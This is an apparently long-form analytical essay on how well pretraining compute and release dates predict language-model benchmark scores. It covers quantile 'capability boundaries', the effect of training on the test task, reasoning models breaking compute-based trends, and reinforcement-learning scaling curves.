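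The residuals are large, so a prediction for a single model could be far off. Even among models from the same developer in the same period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. At the published slope, that is the difference between scoring 35% and 65%.

### Holding the recipe fixed

To separate the effect of compute from that of date, Ho and colleagues first measure how much capability rises with compute within each of three Llama families, where the training recipe stays the same. They then subtract the contribution of compute from every frontier model's capability and measure how fast the remainder grows. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With compute held constant, it would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year. On these figures, a forecast from compute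 alone would miss around half of each year's progress.

Their method avoids confounding compute with release date, but it relies on a few models per family, and the results differ between families. Llama 3.1 gained much less from extra compute than Llama 2 did, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Depending on the family, the gain at constant compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the total. Expressed as compute, the central estimate is a sixfold gain per year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold.

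These rates let us estimate how much the release date should have helped in the backtest. At 3.5-fold per year and a slope of 0.79, better methods add 0.43 to the logit each year. A model that would have scored 50% scores about 61% a year later with the same compute, so a fixed compute curve is 11 points too low by then. Over three months the shortfall is only about 3 points (somewhat more in practice, because the models in the fit are older than the cutoff). The windows were probably too short for better methods to matter much, which would explain why the two direct fits came out so close. Over two or three years the date should have a clearer advantage, but nobody has run that comparison.

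If release date predicts scores because it stands in for better methods, describing those methods should also improve predictions. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the architecture and training data of 92 open pretrained models and used them, along with parameter and token counts, to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding the architecture and data details reduced the error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. The mean absolute error fell from 3.9 to 3.2 points on HellaSwag and from 8.1 to 6.9 on HumanEval. These useful but modest gains may not carry over to later and larger models, because the researchers divided the models at random rather than by date and chose a method suited to filling gaps between known models.

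### If compute stops growing on schedule

Release date and compute give similar forecasts as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate. Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. They assumed that developers need compute both for training and for the experiments that lead to better methods, so slower growth in compute slows both sources of progress. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

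They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. A simple extrapolation by date has models completing month-long tasks half the time in 2029, while the compute-based forecast gives 2033. At 80% reliability, the compute-based forecast is seven years later than the extrapolation by date.

The size of the delay depends on the disputable assumptions that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute and that the time horizon has doubled steadily every seven months since 2019. Ho and colleagues point to evidence that the doubling time had already shortened to about four months in 2024. Still, a forecaster who uses only dates is implicitly assuming that compute will keep growing as before.

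## Does a curve fitted to one generation hold for the next at the same compute?

If better methods can raise a score from 50% to about 61% in a year without extra compute, a compute curve goes out of date even for new models no larger than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly this happens, using thousands of open models post-trained in many different ways. Most of their curves held from one period to the next, but the curve for difficult math problems did not.

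### The best score a budget can buy

Post-trained versions of the same pretrained model (the base model) can score very differently, and a curve through their average would mostly follow the weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues instead ask how high a score good post-training can reach. At each level of compute they estimate the 98th percentile, which is the score that only 2% of models exceed. They call the resulting curve a capability boundary:

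boundary = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C)

C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor and L is the height of the rise. The slope b can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute increases.

They chose a percentile over the highest score because the highest score depends on how many versions of a base model people have made. A base model with 200 versions will usually have a higher top score than an equally good base model with 10.

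Ordinary curve fitting minimizes squared errors, which leads to an average. To fit a percentile, statisticians use quantile regression, which minimizes the pinball loss. This loss treats models above and below the boundary very differently:

- a model r points above the boundary adds 0.98 × r
- a model r points below the boundary adds 0.02 × r

Suppose 100 models have the same compute. Raising the boundary by one point reduces the loss by 0.98 for each model above the boundary and increases it by 0.02 for each model below.

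| Models above the boundary | Saved by raising it one point | Cost of raising it one point | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 | 1.90 | Raise it |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | Leave it |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.98 | Lower it |

The loss is therefore lowest when 2 of the 100 models are above the boundary, which makes it the 98th percentile.

The researchers smooth the sharp corner in this loss to make the fitting easier. The smoothing raises the boundary wherever scores lie close together. If every model scored exactly 50%, the 98th percentile would be 50%, but the smoothed formula would put the boundary at about 58%. When the researchers varied the amount of smoothing on BBH and MATH, it made little difference. It probably matters more on GPQA, where scores are more tightly clustered.

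### Testing one period on the next

The main data come from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, divided into four periods. The first runs from mid-2022 to June 2024, and the others are the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. Testing the boundary fitted to each period on the next one gives three tests on each of six benchmarks. All the tests stay within the earlier period's range of compute, so they measure drift over time, not extrapolation to larger models.

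A 98th percentile depends on very few models. The second period has about 360 models, counting only versions of base models that have at least ten, so about seven should lie above the boundary. Nearly three-quarters of the 360 are versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. Ruan and colleagues had to treat the training compute of their Mistral models as unknown, so at least Mistral 7B's position on the compute axis is uncertain.

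### How large the errors are

The coverage error is the share of later models at or below the boundary, minus the intended 98%. An error of −2% means that 96% are at or below it and 4% are above, twice as many as intended. An error of +2%, the maximum, means that no model is above it.

The researchers compared the sigmoid with two simpler boundaries: a constant for all levels of compute, and a step function with one value for each range of compute. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks and three tests, using the absolute values of the coverage errors.

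| Boundary | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1.84% | 2.21% | 0.00408 | 0.00493 |
| Steps | 1.66% | 2.81% | 0.00401 | 0.00500 |
| Constant | 4.12% | 3.60% | 0.00535 | 0.00623 |

The sigmoid's coverage error rises by less than 0.4 percentage points from one period to the next. Even a perfect boundary would have some error. In a group of 50 models, one should be above the boundary on average, but by chance there will often be none or two, and this variation alone produces an average error of about 1.5 percentage points.

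On the next period, the sigmoid's pinball loss is 21% lower than the constant's, so knowing a model's compute helps predict how well its best versions will score. The steps do almost as well as the sigmoid, so these results are stronger evidence for using compute than for the S-shape.

Coverage error stays small even when a boundary is much too high. A boundary of 100% for every model would have an error of only +2%. The pinball loss does penalize this mistake, since a model that scored 40% would add 0.012 to the loss, more than twice the sigmoid's average.

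### Where the boundary moved

The averages combine four stable benchmarks with two that drifted. The boundaries in this table come from a fit to all periods together.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Result on the next period |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.563 | Coverage error within 2% |
| BBH | 0.700 | Coverage error within 2% |
| GPQA | 0.424 | Coverage error within 2% |
| MUSR | 0.535 | Coverage error within 2% |
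| IFEval | 0.828 | Boundary too low in the first test |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.539 | Boundary too low, mostly in the first test |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models above the boundary was at most about double the expected share. That is a good result for a curve based only on pretraining compute. It is less impressive on GPQA, where guessing earns 25% and the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is only 42%, so scores had little room to vary.

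On MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems), and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more later models than expected scored above the boundary. The largest deviations were in a few ranges of medium to high compute. Across these four periods, the mathematics boundary moved most clearly in the first test, although the abstract describes it as advancing consistently. With boundaries drawn by model size instead of compute, the curves for both benchmarks also rose early and then tended to settle.

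The first test may exaggerate the drift somewhat because it compares models pooled from about two years with those from the following quarter, while the other two compare neighboring quarters.

MATH and IFEval are also the benchmarks on which post-training helps most. The original base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. This helps explain the drift at the same compute, because a new post-training method can change a model's scores without changing the compute that went into the base model.

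The answer format may also matter. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, models choose from fixed options on BBH, GPQA and MUSR, but on MATH they must write an answer that exactly matches the correct one. IFEval also tests written responses. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of format from that of post-training.

Even boundaries that have been stable may shift later in a benchmark's life. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first version of the leaderboard, which used older tests. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose a great deal between the first and second periods. By the third, all the benchmarks were saturated, and more compute brought little or no gain on any except MMLU. Hugging Face explains in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that some instruction-tuning datasets had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA.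 A compute curve fitted to GSM8K scores from the first period would soon have been badly wrong.

### The boundary for a 13B model

The paper's most dramatic figures come from a separate statistical model of how the boundary depends on parameter count and release date, which estimates the 98th percentile for language models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the combined data.

| Benchmark | Earliest boundary | Latest boundary |
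|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The best small models went from failing almost every hard math problem to solving nearly all of them, but they still get about half the questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Model size also matters more on MMLU-Pro. If the fitted model uses natural logarithms, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters at the latest date raises the MMLU-Pro boundary from 52% to about 70%, but the MATH boundary only from 94% to 98%.

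Models of the same size now train on much more text, so these changes aren't drift at fixed compute. Llama 3 8B used nearly nine times as much compute as Llama 2 7B, mostly because it trained on more text. Some of the rise from 0.03 to 0.94 must therefore be due to compute. Both figures are also estimates at the ends of a fitted trend, where estimates are usually least reliable.

Compute is unlikely to explain the whole rise on MATH. A 13B model reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about 13 trillion tokens, and the boundary fitted to all periods is only 0.54 at that compute. The gap between 0.54 and 0.94 suggests how much a curve fitted to old and new models together can underestimate scores on a benchmark where they are still rising.

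### Newer models and closed models

The leaderboard closed in March 2025. To see whether the boundaries survived, the researchers tested about 2,000 other open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. (This is the abstract's round figure. The main text gives 2,400, and a table of the models by family adds up to 1,346.)

The old boundaries still lay above the best new scores, with MATH again the main exception. The MATH boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end, and models with less compute showed little sign of a general improvement. For the other benchmarks, this is the longest test of the method, since some of the models came out a year after the leaderboard closed.

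This test is weaker than the dates suggest, because most of the new models are versions of old base models. Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 1.5B account for 267 of the 1,346 models in the table. Among the named families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 are clearly new, and they have 171 models between them. The comparison also mainly checks whether the old boundary was too low. A boundary that was too high would pass, as it would with coverage error.

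Fewer scores and compute estimates are available for closed models. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA questions, the boundary rises clearly with compute. On MATH Level 5 and on mock versions of the AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, Zhang and colleagues found no pattern of gains from more compute. More compute may still improve math performance, because large differences in post-training can hide a trend and MATH scores near the ceiling leave little room for one. But a forecaster who knew only these models' pretraining compute could have predicted very little about their math scores.

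The researchers also fitted boundaries to the principal components of the open models' scores. The first three components accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the boundary for the first (PC-1) rose clearly with compute, while the other two were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern within model families. Compute is likely to be a poor predictor of scores on benchmarks that depend heavily on components other than PC-1.

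### Training on the test task

Scores can rise at the same compute because developers have found better ways to train models in general, or because they have prepared the models for the kinds of questions on the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the second possibility in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers can prepare a model this way without showing it any test questions, for example by adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting training text as questions and answers, or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

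The study covers 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them at November 2023, around the time that developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. They then fitted this equation:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, and cₑ is the log compute at which scores begin to rise above r. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much higher newer models score at the same compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. A curve fitted only to the older models would have underpredicted newer models' scores by about these amounts.

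Next, the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math examples. The gap between the newer and older models shrank to half a point or less on both benchmarks, because the older models gained much more from the fine-tuning.

They tested this explanation by deliberately creating a similar gap. They fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, which gave those copies an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger than the newer models' advantage. When they then fine-tuned both groups, that advantage disappeared as well.

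The researchers then changed only the format of the questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when scored the usual way, by comparing the probabilities the model gives each answer. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU to the probability comparison removed most of the newer models' lead there. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more. Memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation, since the ARC and HellaSwag questions were the same in both formats.

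Fine-tuning on practice examples also made scores easier to predict from compute. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 examples, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and R² for a straight line through the scores rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Model families also differed less. Qwen 1.5 had looked much more efficient than Llama 2 and Pythia, but all three followed similar curves after fine-tuning. Differences in preparation for the tests may therefore explain some of the differences in efficiency that make compute a poor predictor across developers.

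### How much of the drift this explains

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better primarily because they had trained more on the test task. The evidence is strong on MMLU, where changing the format removes the gap without any fine-tuning. It is weaker on GSM8K, because training on 600,000 math examples teaches a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. The older models might therefore have caught up even if the newer ones were ahead because of better general training. The GSM8K estimate is also imprecise. In a more detailed analysis, the estimated remaining advantage was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real difference of 5 or 6 points.

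The same fine-tuning worked less well on benchmarks from the second leaderboard, as the next table shows in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage | Remaining gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MUSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gap was statistically significant only on MMLU-Pro and MATH, perhaps because the practice data was a poor match for these two tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after practice and was no longer significant.

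The adjustment depends on having the right practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores, which makes comparisons between models unstable. It proposes an alternative that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set.

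The results for MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MUSR may be compatible with the stable boundaries that Zhang and colleagues found for these benchmarks. The gaps are only 1.4 to 3.6 points, and November 2023 falls within the first of their four periods, so much of the change may have happened before their first test began. A boundary near the top of hundreds of post-trained versions should also shift less between generations than a curve through base models, because some of those versions will already have been trained heavily for the task.

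Gains in mathematics are harder to explain this way. In the test-task study, the best and worst pretrained models were only about 16 points apart on MATH Level 5, and the newer models' advantage was 1.6 points. The later rise to a boundary of 94% is much larger than either difference, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are more likely causes.

Leaked questions could also raise math scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by predicting models' scores on the 2025 AIME from their scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. If questions had leaked, models released after the AIME should have done better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted. The 90 models showed a small difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This makes a large effect from leaks less likely, though the researchers don't rule out a modest one. The test would also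 miss leaks that raised both scores.

A forecaster can correct for the drift without knowing its cause by refitting the curve as new models come out. Refitting can take much less than the full evaluation budget. By choosing which models to test, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of that budget, and with only 5% on GPQA and MUSR. But refitting only works after someone has released models that use the new methods, so it would not have predicted the rise in math scores.

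## What did reasoning models change?

Refitting a compute curve for each new generation works only if the next generation gains from compute in roughly the same way as the last. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Their gains came largely from things that pretraining compute doesn't measure.

### Gains that the formula leaves out

One of these is reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. The other is the computation a model uses while answering. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every extra token costs computation. If r is what the training adds to the logit and t is what the longer reasoning adds, the compute curve becomes:

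ln( score / (1 − score) ) = a + b · log₁₀ C + r + t

For the older models, r and t are close to zero, so a curve fitted to them estimates only a and b. Its prediction for a reasoning model leaves out r + t. Developers add reasoning because it raises scores, so the prediction will usually be too low, and averaging over many models won't cancel the error.

The invented curve from earlier has b = 1.5 and a score of 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP. If r + t is also 1.5, reasoning raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the model then scores 82%, so the forecast is 32 points too low. At 10²⁵ FLOP, reasoning raises the score from 82% to 95%, so the forecast is only 13 points too low.

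Adding the extra training to C barely raises the predicted score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. On the invented curve, 3.75% more compute raises a score of 50% by about 0.6 percentage points.

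The error can have the opposite sign on tasks unlike those used in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same math problems and tested them on other subjects. On BoxNet, a task from a collection of reasoning puzzles, Qwen3-14B's single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma 3 12B's fell.

### How large is the gap?

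A clean backtest would fit benchmark scores to pretraining compute using models from before September 2024, then check the fit's predictions against the reasoning models that followed. None of the three studies does this. Pimpale and colleagues' data end in September 2024, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues included later open models and found the large drift on MATH, but they did not separate reasoning training from other post-training.

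Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* comes closer. The researchers fitted a sigmoid relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 at its high setting. The equivalent gain in percentage points depends on the slope. A ninefold increase would raise a model at 50% to about 68% with the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro, or to 81% with the invented slope of 1.5.

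Across GPQA Diamond and two sets of competition math problems, the gain for early reasoning models was on the order of tenfold. The central estimate for the Claude models was similar, but the range ran from no gain to a hundredfold gain. This range is wide partly because few models have both scores and compute estimates, and because the researchers had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also ignored improvements in pretraining, and think this may have made the estimates too low.

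The Claude comparison helps separate r from t because users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning on and off. Epoch AI found that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally to the equivalent compute. But switching on extended reasoning made the answers 10 to 20 times longer, and higher limits on reasoning length tended to bring larger gains. The equal split therefore applies only to the settings tested.

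Comparisons on one benchmark can overstate how capable reasoning models are if the benchmark suits them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public version of Ho and colleagues' capability scale, is a broader measure. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The table uses ECI values from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gain in index points | Rough equivalent in compute |
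|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (129.4) | o1 (142.7) | 13.3 | 8 to 48 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 7.5 | 3 to 9 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 | 3 to 7 times |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 5.7 | 2 to 5 times |

The last column was calculated from the Llama models in the same data and is not a published estimate. From Llama 2 7B to 70B, ten times the compute added 15.2 points. From Llama 3.1 8B to 405B, each tenfold increase in compute added about 7.9 points on average. The compute equivalents could be larger, since going from 70B to 405B added only 3.5 points for about six times the compute.

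The paired models also differ in ways other than reasoning. DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so that comparison probably understates the gain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini at its medium setting an index of 142, close to o1's. At that setting, it scored 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems.

Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores from matched pairs, while most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. The researchers found little sign of a benefit on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photo was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Math answers are easier to train on because they are easy to check automatically, but the researchers found exceptions and doubt that anyone can predict how much scores on a given benchmark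 will improve.

The old relation between pretraining compute and scores still roughly held for GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted the relation to eight Llama 3 models and used it to extrapolate from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the trend. Two years of better methods should have put GPT-4.5 above the trend anyway, so the result is only a rough confirmation, but it suggests that the break came from what reasoning added rather than from a failure of pretraining.

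### GPT-5 and the missing compute figures

Compute curves also need a value for C, but according to Costa's records, developers no longer publish one for many of the leading models. Estimates may be far off. *Transformer*, a publication about AI, reports that each GPT generation was roughly 100 times as large as the last, and that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone. That implies about 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and, with tmychow's factor of ten, about 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 for GPT-4.5, 40 times as much. At the two Llama slopes, this difference alone changes a prediction by 13 to 24 index points.

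GPT-5 broke the trend toward more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so they could scale up post-training cheaply. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning methods are worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, a $20 million pretraining run with the same $2 million of post-training can match it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller model because post-training at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time, experimentation and data while competitors were catching up.

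A curve that rises with compute predicts a lower score for any model trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 has an index of 137.6 and GPT-5 has 150.0, so a curve through GPT-4.5 would be more than 12 points too low for GPT-5 at any amount of compute below GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. With the Llama slopes, tripling GPT-4's compute gives an index of at most 130 to 133, but o3 reached 147. Some of that gap comes from ordinary improvements in method, but the best non-reasoning models of late 2024 reached only about 135.

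A forecaster in 2023 might nevertheless have predicted GPT-5's score well by assuming, as the old trend suggested, that it would use 100 times as much compute as GPT-4. The same slopes would then have put its score between 142 and 157. The prediction would have been close only because two large errors canceled, one in the compute estimate and one in the curve. A backtest with GPT-5's actual compute would expose both errors.

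Deciding what to count as training compute, C, is also getting harder. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training text for a smaller one. Counting the large model's training toward the smaller model's compute could change the smaller model's position on the curve by orders of magnitude.

### Dates did not solve the problem

A line through release dates can absorb steady progress in methods, but it fails if progress speeds up. Suppose someone draws a line through two leading models on the index, GPT-4 (125.8, March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0, June 2024). The models are 464 days apart, so the slope is about 3.3 points a year. The rest is arithmetic:

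| Model | Released | Prediction from the line | Index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 131.6 | 142.3 | 10.7 points too low |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 133.7 | 150.0 | 16.3 points too low |

The index values are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025. In the September 2026 data, GPT-4 is at 126.2 and o1 at 142.7, so the predictions become 131.5 and 133.4. The changes are small, and they occur because later models' scores help determine how difficult each benchmark is, which alters the values of earlier models. No one in June 2024 could therefore have drawn this exact line. The index also sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so the change in pace matters more than the size of that gap. In the December 2025 data, the index rose 4.2 points in the 464 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 points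 in the 413 days to GPT-5.

Two points are also a poor basis for a line. The published interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7. Starting the line at the lower end makes it much steeper, but the predictions for o1 and GPT-5 are still about 6 points too low.

A fairer comparison uses all ten record-setting models without reasoning from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI fitted a line to them and found that scores rose about 6 points a year. For mid-December 2024, the line predicts a score of 134.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 129.0 to 139.2, and o1 scored above that interval. The comparison slightly favors the old trend because the fit includes models released after o1. But in September 2024 o1-mini was still inside the interval, so the first reasoning models alone would not have been enough to show that the trend had broken.

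The timing of the break is less clear than the September 2024 boundary suggests. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the line that best fit 17 record-setting models bends in April 2024, when its slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before o1-preview. But the line had to be continuous, so a sudden jump in the autumn could show up as a bend some months earlier. Ho and colleagues also caution that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint implies.

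Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did allow for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to expanding windows of data and compared them mainly by their errors over the next six months. The four measures of progress were the index, METR's time horizons, a combined math score and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but a break would have been hard to detect with less than a year and a half of earlier data.

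This test uses release dates rather than compute, and the separate lines benefit somewhat from hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit the steeper line to, and couldn't have known that two lines would soon be necessary. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than it is for any particular curve.

### Can reinforcement-learning compute be added?

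The obvious repair is to give reinforcement learning its own curve. Khatri and colleagues did this for single training runs. With H for the GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning, their formula for the pass rate R is:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (H_mid / H)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, H_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The curve is the familiar sigmoid in log compute, with a fitted floor and ceiling.

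They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, and tested it along the way on 1,000 problems kept out of the training data. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 when fitted to the first 50,000 hours and 0.655 when fitted to the full run. That difference of 0.01 is within the noise, since three separate runs of a smaller experiment differed by up to 0.015 in either direction. A power law fitted to the same first half gave a ceiling of 1.0, and leaving out a little more of the early data lowered it to 0.74.

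That extrapolation is accurate, but it only doubles the compute, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude. For a larger model, the researchers extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 hours, or 0.45 orders of magnitude. The pretraining tests on Pythia and the ladder models covered about two orders of magnitude. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, while a benchmark forecast has to predict scores on problems from elsewhere.

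Cheng and colleagues tested that harder case. They fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of two runs with Qwen3-14B, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, with an average R² above 0.99. After that, the run trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on math and code leveled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were reliable for math benchmarks and for average scores, but much less so for coding and planning.

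A curve from one run is also hard to apply to another developer's model. When Khatri and colleagues did one part of the calculation with greater numerical precision, the ceiling in an early experiment rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. So the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning don't just add up, as r and b · log₁₀ C do in the formula above. The value of r depends on the base model and the recipe. The researchers leave it to future work to find a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement-learning data.

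The computation used while answering is easier to measure, because anyone with access to a model can count its tokens. The formula could include it as c · log₁₀ T, where T is the average number of tokens per answer. But testers partly control T, so a forecast would need to specify a setting or a cost limit. It would also need a new estimate of c for each benchmark, since longer reasoning helps far more in math than in guessing where a photo was taken. Reinforcement-learning compute is still the hardest input for an outsider to obtain. Khatri and colleagues report that it grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, but most developers don't publish this figure.

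### A single step or a steeper slope?

The right way to fix the forecasts depends on whether reasoning models gave a one-time boost or made progress permanently faster. If it was a one-time boost, a forecaster can add a constant to the old curve and keep its slope. If progress is permanently faster, the slope has changed, and most of the data from before late 2024 are misleading.

The argument for a one-time boost is that post-training started from a very small share of the compute budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would double the total budget, which developers can't do every few months. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year. Training runs also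 show diminishing returns. Using the B of 1.70 fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run, a run that reaches ten times H_mid has made 98% of its possible gain.

But that saturation applies to one base model and one set of problems. Developers can raise the limit with a larger base model or longer reasoning, and they can extend the training to new kinds of task. Index scores are some evidence that such gains continued. On the September 2026 values, a line through o1 and GPT-5 rises by 11.5 points a year and predicts 159.6 for June 2026. Continuing from GPT-5 at the old rate of about 6.4 points a year gives 155.4. The leading model that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about 3 points above the first projection and 7 above the second.

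This arithmetic suggests a lasting change, at least over those ten months. It can't rule out a slowdown once post-training takes up a large share of the budget, because the period ended before Epoch AI's year had passed. The result also depends on the index. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index with IQ, where a ten-point difference may not represent the same difference in ability at every level. It adds that researchers choose benchmarks partly to suit the models available at the time. If they mostly add tests on which new models are improving quickly, the slope will look steeper than it would for a fixed set of tasks.

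The steeper slope may not apply outside the areas that developers train for. In Epoch AI's comparison, the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover math and programming, where programs can check the answers. The old line still predicted scores best on WeirdML, which also involves programming but gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on those conditions.

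## How did forecasts published in advance turn out?

The line that missed o1 and GPT-5 was reconstructed afterwards. Forecasts published before the models exist are rarer, but they are better evidence. The formulas that Ruan and colleagues published in May 2024 predicted scores well, but only for models released within four months. Three other sets of forecasts covered longer periods: Finnveden's from 2020, those that Steinhardt commissioned or made himself in 2021 and 2022, and those that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025. Of these three, only Finnveden's started from training compute.

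### Finnveden's curves from GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden fitted scores in each category of benchmark against the logarithm of the loss of eight GPT-3 models. He used loss rather than model size because all eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a curve based on size would have understated the gain from larger models trained on the right amount of text. He used formulas from Kaplan and colleagues to work out the parameters, tokens and compute that a lower loss would require. He forecast that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough.

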